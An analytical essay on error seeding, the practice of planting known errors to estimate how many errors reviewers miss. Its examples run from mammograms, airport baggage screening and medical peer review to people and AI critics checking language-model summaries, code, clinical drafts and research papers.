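Measuring ordinary performance requires planting so few errors that prevalence hardly changes. Evans and colleagues did this by adding 50 cancers, which raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case, and the team suggests using the method for routine audits.

Planting errors at a low rate means waiting longer for a precise estimate. The study's figures imply that the radiologists read about 7,000 ordinary mammograms in those nine months. The 50 planted cancers put the miss rate at 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. By the formula given earlier for the number of errors to plant, estimating a total to within 10% at this detection rate would take about 165 planted cancers, or some 23,000 mammograms and two and a half years at the same pace. There would have been about 21 natural cancers, so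 even this slow planting tripled the number of cancers the radiologists met.

Telling reviewers about the planting is fairer to them but may change how they work. Chen and Howe told their observers that many of the images were extras, all containing a target. These raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The observers took 23 seconds on average to decide an image had no target, compared with 14 seconds when they worked in pairs without extra images. They probably found more targets, and they gave more false alarms. In a second experiment, with fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, the rates of detection and false alarms both rose again, while the observers' ability to tell targets from other marks stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose the method to a breast-screening service but decided not to recommend it.

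The procedure they used for comparison had two people read each image and a third settle disagreements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing about the extra images. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer to isolating it. People who were filmed as they searched found more targets overall, but the disadvantage for rare targets relative to common ones was just as large. Reviewers who know they are being tested may therefore do better than usual at every prevalence.

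### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three purposes: the pictures make threats less rare, give screeners feedback they would almost never get from real threats, and measure each screener's performance. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who finds too few of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

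In most laboratory experiments, feedback mainly confirms that empty images were empty, which makes rare targets easier to miss. Threat image projection instead gives feedback on threats, so it should make them seem more common. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though these airports may differ in other ways.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the fictional threats. Fifty-one screeners rated how realistic the threats were in a sample of 600 images.

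| Where the software placed the threat | Looked artificial or was an unlikely hiding place |
|---|---|
| In a bag or suitcase | 8% |
| Among loose items in a tray | 65% |
| All images | 34% |

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. Some of the fictional guns, for instance, lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put one. The detectability ratio is therefore probably below 1, but nobody can calculate it from these data because real bombs in luggage are too rare to compare against. Screeners who do well on fictional threats also do well on a separate certification test, so the fictional-threat scores are more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many threats get through.

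In covert tests, by contrast, undercover agents got weapons and fake explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, Fortune (2015) reports. This result can't be compared directly with the 88%, because the covert tests involved the whole checkpoint, including metal detectors and hand searches, and the agents could hide things more skilfully than the software does. AirlineRatings' *Disturbing data* quotes Jack Riley of the RAND Corporation, who thinks the agents' knowledge of concealment probably inflated the failure rate. Planted threats can be too easy or too hard to detect, and these two programmes may well err in opposite directions.

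Governments may hold better evidence, but Becker and colleagues note that the performance data on threat image projection are classified. The US government's own data also had gaps. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally.

### From images to documents

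Nearly all of this research concerns people looking at pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the effect has appeared in searches involving letters, lines, road hazards, moving displays, baggage, mammograms and skin lesions. There is little evidence about code, papers or AI answers, so applying these findings to them is a guess, though a reasonable one.

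Prevalence depends on what counts as an item, which can be hard to decide. If 5 of a program's 500 lines are faulty, prevalence is 1% by line but 100% by program. A reviewer who finds something in every program has little reason to give up early. The mixed experiments may be more relevant here, because one kind of error, such as a leaked password, can be very rare even if errors overall are common.

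Approving short AI answers one by one more closely resembles visual search. Lijo's model of a worker who checks less when fewer errors are likely predicts the same pattern for a different reason. If this pattern holds, better AI systems would get less thorough reviews. For example, if an AI system's errors fell from 10% of its answers to 2%, and its reviewers' miss rate rose from 19% to 31%, as it did for the tools, the errors that reviewers miss would fall from 1.9 to 0.6 per 100 answers. That is a threefold improvement, compared with fivefold if the miss rate had stayed the same. The errors they find would fall almost sixfold, from 8.1 to 1.4 per 100, so a team that only counted reported errors would think the system had improved more than it had.

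## What human reviewers miss in papers and code written by people

In three experiments, researchers planted errors in a manuscript and sent it to a medical journal's reviewers, who missed most of the errors.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation into a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, had accepted but not yet published. They sent it to about 400 of the journal's reviewers without telling them that it was a test. Martyn (2011) reports in *Peer review* that a few reviewers commented on four or five errors, more of them on one or two, and many on none. *The Peer Review Process* adds that nobody found more than five of the eight.

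The experiment also tested hiding the authors' names from reviewers and having reviewers sign their reports. Neither change helped reviewers find more errors. Martyn cites two further trials that did not show any advantage for signed reports.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious manuscript with major and minor errors built in. Most reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection found more of the errors than those who recommended acceptance.

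### Does training help?

The largest experiment, also at the BMJ, tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a home-study package, and a third got neither.

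*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, a miss rate of 71%. The table shows how many they found in the other two papers, with the miss rates in brackets.

| | No training | Studied at home | Attended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 (76%) | 3.14 (65%) | 2.96 (67%) |
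| Third paper | 2.71 (70%) | 3.37 (63%) | 3.18 (65%) |

Training helped a little on the second paper. On the third, about six months later, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first results. The untrained group found, on average, 0.58 more errors in the third paper than in the second, which is more than half the apparent benefit of training. The third paper may have been easier, or practice may have helped. Weaker reviewers were also dropping out, as those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from 10 studies that reviewer training may slightly improve error detection.

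The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, in which participants are not assigned properly by chance. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. The 2008 paper says that editors should not expect reviewers to find errors concerning the context of the study in particular.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but even together, reviewers can miss many errors. If two people drawn at random from this pool had reviewed the first paper separately, together they would have missed at least 51% of the major errors on average (0.71 squared), and three people together would have missed at least 36%. These are minimums because reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors.

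### Errors that reviewers notice but don't report

All three experiments counted an error as found only if the reviewer wrote it down. Greenhalgh and Wells, in separate letters to *Times Higher Education*, dispute an article about the failings of peer review by Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ. Greenhalgh, who was a reviewer in the eight-error experiment, recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering a fuller list, which the editors never requested. She is sure that many other reviewers did something similar and then returned to their regular work.

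Her review was adequate, because an editor doesn't need eight reasons to reject a paper. But the experiment could have credited her with at most three errors, even if she had noticed more.

This kind of stopping could greatly increase the measured miss rate. Suppose reviewers have a 50% chance of noticing each of nine errors but never list more than three. They would report 2.9 errors on average and miss 68%, which is close to the BMJ result. If the same reviewers received an ordinary paper with only one major error, their miss rate would be 50%. Planting many serious errors in one manuscript can therefore make reviewers look worse than they are in normal work.

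The BMJ's results don't fit a simple rule of stopping at three errors, though. If every reviewer had done that, about 91% would have reported exactly three, and the standard deviation would have been about 0.4. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the actual standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9. Even if nobody had stopped early and all the reviewers had been equally good, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Reviewers must have differed a good deal, either in how many errors they noticed or in how many they bothered to list.

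Stopping also can't explain why reviewers who did not reject the paper missed so much. They had not found enough to condemn it, so they had no such reason to stop, yet most did not report the biased randomisation. Some may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, but that would also be a serious mistake and would leave the editor just as badly informed. The same goes for the reviewers in the eight-error experiment who reported none of the errors.

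Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper, and their design can't show how many. The other two experiments have the same limitation. The BMJ trial also can't show whether training made reviewers notice more errors or report more of the ones they noticed. The training covered what editors want from a review as well as how to appraise a trial, and the trained reviewers did not generally take longer. Any of these experiments could have tested for unreported errors by asking reviewers for a complete list, or by showing them the planted errors afterwards and asking which ones they had noticed. Reviewers might claim to have noticed more than they did, so asking for the list first would be safer.

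A published paper contains the same number of errors whether its reviewers failed to notice them or just failed to mention them, since the authors can't correct errors nobody tells them about. But the remedies differ. Training may help reviewers who don't notice errors, while an editor can get reviewers like Greenhalgh to report more of the errors they notice just by asking.

### Natural flaws that earn no credit

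The BMJ manuscripts were based on real papers, which probably had flaws of their own. A reviewer who pointed out four of those flaws and none of the planted ones would have scored zero. Schroter and colleagues also had two editors rate the overall quality of each review. Those ratings give such a reviewer some credit but don't show how many of the paper's original flaws the reviewer found.

Without that number, nobody can use the published counts to estimate how many natural flaws the manuscripts had. Someone would have to go back to the reviews and decide whether each of the other complaints was right. In a scientific paper that is often a matter of opinion, as when a reviewer says the sample was too small.

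A few reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, they either assumed the papers must be good or realised someone had tampered with them and looked harder. The first reaction raises the miss rate and the second lowers it, so it's unclear which way this biased the result.

### What happens when reviewers know what to look for

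Code reviewers may miss a security flaw because they are concentrating on whether the program works. But in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired developers specifically to look for security flaws in a small web application, and none found all the known flaws. More experienced developers were not necessarily better. The reviewers had no paper to reject, so they had less reason to stop after the first serious problem, but the study can't rule out that they noticed some flaws without reporting them. Developers who reported more false alarms also tended to find more real flaws, perhaps because they worked harder or were more willing to report something they weren't sure about.

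Braz and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, found that developers asked to focus on security were much more likely to find the vulnerabilities in a code change than those simply asked to review it. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. Many of the misses without the security instruction therefore came from inattention to security rather than a lack of knowledge. The comparison alone can't show whether some developers noticed a vulnerability and didn't mention it, although that seems unlikely.

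A measured miss rate therefore applies only to reviewers who received the same instructions. If a company tells its developers to look for security flaws during a test and uses the result to judge its ordinary reviews, it will underestimate how many flaws get through.

Instructions can also bias the seeding estimate during the test if they favour the same kind of error as the planted ones. Suppose a program has 20 natural security flaws and 80 other errors, and all the planted errors are security flaws. An instruction to look for security flaws raises the share of them found from 20% to 60%, but the reviewers pay less attention to everything else.

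| | Ordinary review | Told to focus on security |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws found, natural and planted | 20% | 60% |
| Other errors found | 50% | 40% |
| Natural errors found | 4 + 40 = 44 | 12 + 32 = 44 |
| Estimated natural total | 44 / 0.2 = 220 | 44 / 0.6 = 73 |

The reviewers find 44 of the 100 natural errors under both sets of instructions, but one estimate is more than double the true total and the other is about a quarter too low. Using the planted flaws to estimate only the natural security flaws avoids this problem and gives an estimate of 20 in both cases.

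### Looking for errors and still missing them

People can miss errors even when told to look for them. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. In one table, for instance, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the paper gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The paper had 39 known discrepancies, none of them planted. Readers missed 95.3% of them on average, and most readers (62%) found none.

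Half of the readers were medical students, but experience made only a modest difference. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found 11.5% of the discrepancies. Most readers (82%) missed even the easiest discrepancy. None of the 260 noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure grade of −24.8, on a scale that has no negative grades.

When Cole and colleagues asked the readers afterwards what they had been doing, many said they had been looking for the study's conclusions or comparing its two groups of patients. Only 30% described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies. So some of the misses came from readers who were doing a different task from the one they were given. Every reader had been given the instruction, so Cole and colleagues couldn't measure how much it helped.

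The study handles two of the other difficulties better than the journal experiments did. Readers did not have to recommend whether to publish the paper, so they had no reason to stop after finding enough to reject it. They also got credit for discrepancies that weren't on the researchers' list of 37, and they found two. The researchers removed some statistical problems from the count because readers might have noticed them without thinking they fitted the definition. That addresses one reason for not reporting an error, though readers may still have had others.

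The 4.7% of natural discrepancies that these readers found is not directly comparable with the 29% of planted errors that BMJ reviewers found in their first paper, so dividing one by the other (0.16) does not give a detectability ratio. The readers and the kinds of error were different. The heart study had also already been through peer review and a later statistical re-review, so the easier discrepancies may already have been removed.

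People can do much better at the same kind of task. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists separately read 100 trial reports and a senior scientist checked their findings. The four agreed on 479 discrepancies.

| Found by | Discrepancies |
|---|---|
| One of the three scientists | 299 |
| Two | 78 |
| All three | 69 |
| Only the senior scientist | 33 |

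The three found an average of 221 each, or 46% of the 479, and took about as long per paper as Cole's readers (a median of 23 minutes, compared with 20). But the 479 include only the discrepancies that these four people found, so 46% overstates the share each of them caught. In Cole's study, most of the list came from a long analysis by other people.

The overlaps give a rough estimate of how many discrepancies are missing from the 479. For three readers, the exact version of Chao's lower bound on the number they all missed is 2/3 × 299² / (2 × 78), or about 382. The senior scientist found only 33 of those, which would leave about 350 that nobody found and lower each scientist's detection rate from 46% to about 27%. The bound would be too high if the three tended to look for different kinds of discrepancy, which can't be ruled out from the counts.

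## What human reviewers miss in language-model outputs

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people find flaws in short summaries, and whether criticisms written by a language model help them. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. For every text, one of OpenAI's paid annotators wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and a model wrote a third summary.

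Six other annotators then looked for flaws. Each saw one of the three summaries, either on its own or with up to eight criticisms from the model. They had no time limit and were told to work long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. The writer of the misleading summary wrote down its intended flaw (usually only one) and later judged what the others had found.

| Misleading summaries | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
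|---|---|---|
| Annotators who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of all criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and new criticisms per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The annotators missed 73% of the intended flaws on their own and 55% with help, both far above the 10% that the instructions allowed. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, giving 95% intervals of about 63% to 83% and 45% to 65%.

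If the new criticisms are treated as natural flaws, the last row allows a rough seeding estimate. Without help, the annotators found 0.18 natural flaws per summary and 27% of the planted ones, which gives an estimate of 0.18 / 0.27, or 0.67 natural flaws per summary. With help, the estimate is 0.24 / 0.45, or 0.53. The two estimates agree well enough for such small counts, but this doesn't show that the detectability ratio is 1. If natural flaws were twice as easy to find as planted ones, with help and without it, both estimates would be double the true number and would still agree.

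The 73% also applies to text that a person wrote to mislead. Nobody had a list of flaws for the summaries the model wrote. Annotators working alone criticised 54% of those summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the model's criticisms, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. The extra criticisms could have pointed to real flaws or been false alarms that the annotators accepted from the model, which is why Saunders and colleagues also asked for intended flaws. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed with help, so most of the extra ones were probably valid, at least in the misleading summaries.

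### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues did something similar with programs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming requests, most of them in Python. In one example, the original function makes a list of n separate empty lists. The altered version makes a list of n references to the same empty list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

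Contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability a, the bug passes this check with probability 1 − a³. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing, and one that it catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance. The check therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce it strictly, but they say that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, probably because contractors whose bugs failed had to think of trickier ones.

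Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT then reviewed the code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code, look things up and decline a task, though they declined only 4%. Another contractor read each review alongside a description of the bug and judged whether the review mentioned that bug.

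The human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either of two AI critics, ChatGPT itself and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. The paper shows the human rate only as a bar in a chart. The selection of bugs can't explain the result, because contractors chose bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have hurt the AI critics more than the people. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs inserted in the same way, but ChatGPT beat the human reviewers without it.

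McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the missed bugs, starting with the most important: people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some bugs were hard to spot. The first reason is similar to one for the BMJ's reviewers, who may have noticed errors without listing them. The AI critics reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

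Contractors wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's review. These joint reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added new ones. The joint reviews therefore aren't independent of the critic's, which rules out using capture–recapture on the two.

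### Inserted bugs and bugs that someone had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, using answers that an earlier human rater had marked down for a clear problem.

| | Inserted bugs | Bugs already caught |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Contractors | ChatGPT |
| How they were selected | An AI critic was supposed to miss each at least once in three attempts | A human rater had noticed each one |
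| Human reviews that left out no clear and severe problem | Fewer | More |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |

The inserted bugs were harder for people to find even though they were more serious, so severity is a poor guide to difficulty.

Neither set gives the miss rate for all of ChatGPT's natural bugs. The second set contains only natural bugs that a person noticed, so, as with restored errors, it leaves out the ones that people overlook. No earlier reviewer had to find the inserted bugs, but their difficulty depends on what the contractors thought of and on the check with the critic.

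The miss rate for bugs already caught may well be a lower limit on the true miss rate, since errors that one person has noticed are usually easier than average for the next person to find. The miss rate for inserted bugs can't be treated as an upper limit. Inserted bugs are harder to find than the natural bugs that somebody caught, but nobody compared them with the natural bugs that everybody missed. ChatGPT may have made many mistakes that are harder to see than any the contractors invented.

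The difference between the sets also affected training. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, it did better on inserted bugs than on the ones already caught. Training a critic on planted errors can therefore lower its detectability ratio. Suppose a critic finds 60% of both planted and natural errors before training, and 80% of planted errors but still 60% of natural ones afterwards. If there are 100 natural errors, the seeding estimate falls from 100 to 75. The same could happen to human reviewers who train on planted errors and learn which kinds to expect. A second version of CriticGPT, which tried many possible reviews and favoured longer ones, did better on both sets.

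Tests can identify natural bugs without relying on a person to notice them. In an additional experiment, McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of model-written solutions to hard competition problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and an AI critic's comments didn't help significantly. Someone who sees no difference still has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so an accuracy of 70% would mean that people recognised the correct solution in only about 40% of pairs and guessed in the rest. The experiment avoids invented bugs and bugs that people had already found, but it includes only failures that the tests could expose. The team also had to generate many solutions to find pairs this difficult, so the pairs don't represent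 the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Answers rated "flawless"

OpenAI also had a large collection of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that one human annotator had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on many of these answers and, whenever it reported a problem, asked a person to recheck the answer using the critique. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Separately, a second person rated "flawless" answers without any critique and gave a similarly poor rating to only 6%.

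The two percentages are shares of different groups, so they don't show that the critique made people four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, and the 24% is a share of only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The paper doesn't give the number of answers in that second group. Among 1,000 "flawless" answers, the second rating would find about 60 poor ones. If CriticGPT reported problems in 250 of the 1,000, people would confirm 24% of them, which is also 60. If it reported problems in 500, they would confirm 120. Some of those confirmations could also be mistakes, since a confident but false critique can persuade people.

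The second annotator can miss problems too, so 6% is not the share of "flawless" answers that were seriously flawed. If annotators notice 30% of seriously flawed answers, and the ones the first annotator passed are no harder to catch than the rest, then about 20% of the "flawless" answers were seriously flawed. If those answers are harder to catch, which is likely, the share is higher. But annotators also disagree about how bad a flaw is, so some of the 6% may reflect a stricter second annotator.

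All of these experiments used short texts and old models. The passages that Saunders and colleagues used were at most a few thousand words long. The altered programming answers in McAleese and colleagues' training data averaged about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team warns that such snippets don't represent the work of later AI systems, which spans many files. Sumner's million-line change is far larger than anything in these experiments.

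### Doctors checking AI advice

More recent tests come mainly from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. In a simulation, twenty primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether each physician removed the errors before sending the reply.

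On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, so the high average wasn't due to a single error. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. There were only four faulty drafts, though, and another four could have produced quite a different result.

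Because the researchers looked at edits, a physician who noticed an error but left it in as harmless would count as having missed it. A physician who rewrote a whole reply out of habit might remove an error without noticing it. Edits are therefore a sensible measure of which errors reach patients, but they are less informative about which errors physicians notice.

*For the record*, a review of systems that write clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that omissions may be especially hard to catch here too. But it also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than the physicians achieved with messages. Clinicians checking a note may remember what they said and can compare the note with that, while a physician reading a fluent reply to a patient may have to look up the facts first.

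Other experiments test whether wrong advice changes a doctor's own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation uncritically. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

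| Experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The suggestions were simulated and contained no explanation, so the results may not apply to a language model's prose. They also don't show how often the radiologists would have been right without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* mentions a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided, so some of them must have accepted errors they would not have made themselves. The review also says that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check.

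Randomised trials have begun to test this with language models. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one in which physicians used ChatGPT-4o to make diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the question as whether trained physicians who can choose to use the AI make worse diagnoses when its recommendations contain errors than when they don't. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study that found significant automation bias in physicians using an advanced language model, even when the model was wrong.

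A comparison of this kind measures the harm that wrong advice does, not a miss rate. Suppose physicians with error-free advice diagnose 90% of cases correctly. A second group gets wrong advice in half of its cases, and diagnoses 50% of those cases and 90% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is 70%, a drop of 20 points. If only a fifth of the advice were wrong, the drop would be 8 points, although the physicians would be just as bad at noticing wrong advice. Readers of a trial that reports only overall accuracy therefore also need to know how much of the advice was wrong.

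In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with known diagnoses. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in. Because the correct diagnoses were already known, the researchers could identify all of GPT-4's wrong ones, including any the radiologists missed, without having to plant errors.

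| Format of GPT-4's answer | Cases it got wrong, out of 20 | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 7 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

The ranges cover cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong. For the list of five, a case counts as wrong if the first diagnosis was wrong. In 3 of those 7 cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists still usually gave the first one. They seem to have scrutinized the list less than a single answer, even though it offered alternatives.

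Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, so the three groups were not checking the same errors, and those in the list format may have been harder to spot. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. That restriction also removes the cases in which the format could have helped most, so it remains unclear whether the format itself helps.

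### Students repairing AI-written code

Programmers now review a great deal of AI-written code, but little published work since CriticGPT seems to measure how many known bugs professional developers miss in it. The largest recent study with inserted bugs, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), concerns beginners. It analysed 2,636 attempts at programming exercises by 917 students at the University of Auckland.

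The students described what a program should do, and the model GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the code failed hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system had the same model write five faulty versions and gave the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. One inserted bug made a counter go up by two instead of one. The students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, but not which bugs were deliberate.

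| First bug in an attempt | Natural | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose to edit the code | 45% | 68% |
| Edits that led to a working program | 63% | 92% |
| Typical size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |
| Success after any response | 51% | 90% |

The platform showed students which tests had failed, so they always knew that the code was wrong. The figures therefore measure how well they repaired bugs, and dividing 51% by 90% doesn't give a detectability ratio. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because students only received an inserted bug after describing the task well enough for the model to solve it, so stronger students probably got more of them. Some natural bugs arose because the student had asked for the wrong thing, and no small edit would fix those.

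Even so, the study shows how planted bugs can be too easy. The system always inserted the bug into an otherwise correct program, leaving only one small thing to find and fix, whereas a natural failure can involve a wrong approach throughout the program. In the CriticGPT comparison, by contrast, the inserted bugs were harder than the natural ones. But the CriticGPT contractors were supposed to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and their natural bugs were ones that somebody had already caught. The Auckland system accepted the first faulty version that ran, and its natural bugs were whatever failed the tests. Whether planted bugs are easier or harder than natural ones can therefore depend on how researchers select both kinds.

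### Why the miss rates cannot be averaged

The table covers the studies in which people reviewed language-model text or code, or text of the same kind, that contained errors the researchers could identify.

| Study | Reviewers | Known errors | Miss rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | OpenAI's paid annotators | Usually one planted flaw in each misleading summary | 73% alone, 55% with a model's criticisms | No limit |
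| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years' Python | Subtle bugs planted in ChatGPT's code | No figure given, but higher than for two AI critics | Median of about 50 minutes taken per answer |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | Errors in 4 of 18 drafted replies | 67% | No limit stated |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, including a group without AI | GPT-4's own errors in 4 to 7 of 20 cases | 25% to 80% followed, depending on the format | Varied between radiologists |
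| Pădurean and colleagues | 917 students | One bug planted in a correct program, or natural bugs | Not measured, because students saw the failed tests | One week for the whole assignment |

The miss rates of 73% for the annotators and 67% for the physicians are probably similar by coincidence, so they don't show that people miss about 70% of the errors in AI-written text. The annotators' only job was to find flaws that other people had tried to hide. The physicians were answering patients, and had to correct an error to get credit for finding it. If the summary writers had chosen more obvious flaws, the same annotators would have missed fewer of them.

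The radiologists' miss rate depends heavily on how a miss is defined. Suppose radiologists see 100 wrong AI diagnoses, accept 30, correct 50 and replace 20 with a different wrong diagnosis. The miss rate is 30% if a miss means following the AI, as Spitzer and colleagues defined it, and 50% if it means getting the patient's diagnosis wrong, which is closer to how Dratsch and colleagues scored their mammograms.

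Errors were also common in most of these experiments. A third of the summaries had an intended flaw, as did 22% of the drafted replies. If errors are rarer in everyday use, the low-prevalence effect would lead people to miss a larger share of them.

Better models may also raise the miss rate by making errors that are harder to see. Saunders and colleagues found that people criticised the summaries of more capable models less often. AI critics were also less likely to write helpful criticisms of those summaries, even when people had found flaws in them. The studies published in 2026 used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, so the results may not hold for the text and code reviewed today.

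A hospital could use the physicians' 67% miss rate to estimate how many faulty drafts reach its own patients only if its AI system's errors are as easy to catch as the four in the experiment.

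## What AI reviewers miss

AI systems already review research papers in large numbers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool, PAT, checked more than 4,700 papers for authors who were about to submit them to two computer science conferences. Human reviewers miss most errors, so comparing such a tool with them can't show what share of errors the tool misses. Researchers have therefore started planting errors in papers. They can use papers that appeared after a model's training ended, so that it can't have seen the originals.

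### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak worked from a list of 62 kinds of error, ranging from statistical mistakes to unsupported claims about causes. Current models caught his first set of errors too easily, so he made harder ones, often by deleting something the reader needs. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The miss rates therefore depend partly on how hard he chose to make the test.

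Between March and June 2026, he ran the papers through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and through two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error.

| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Miss rate | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 29% | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 34% | 704 |
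| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 40% | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 40% | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 41% | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 43% | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 44% | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 48% | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 58% | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 64% | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 70% | 125 |

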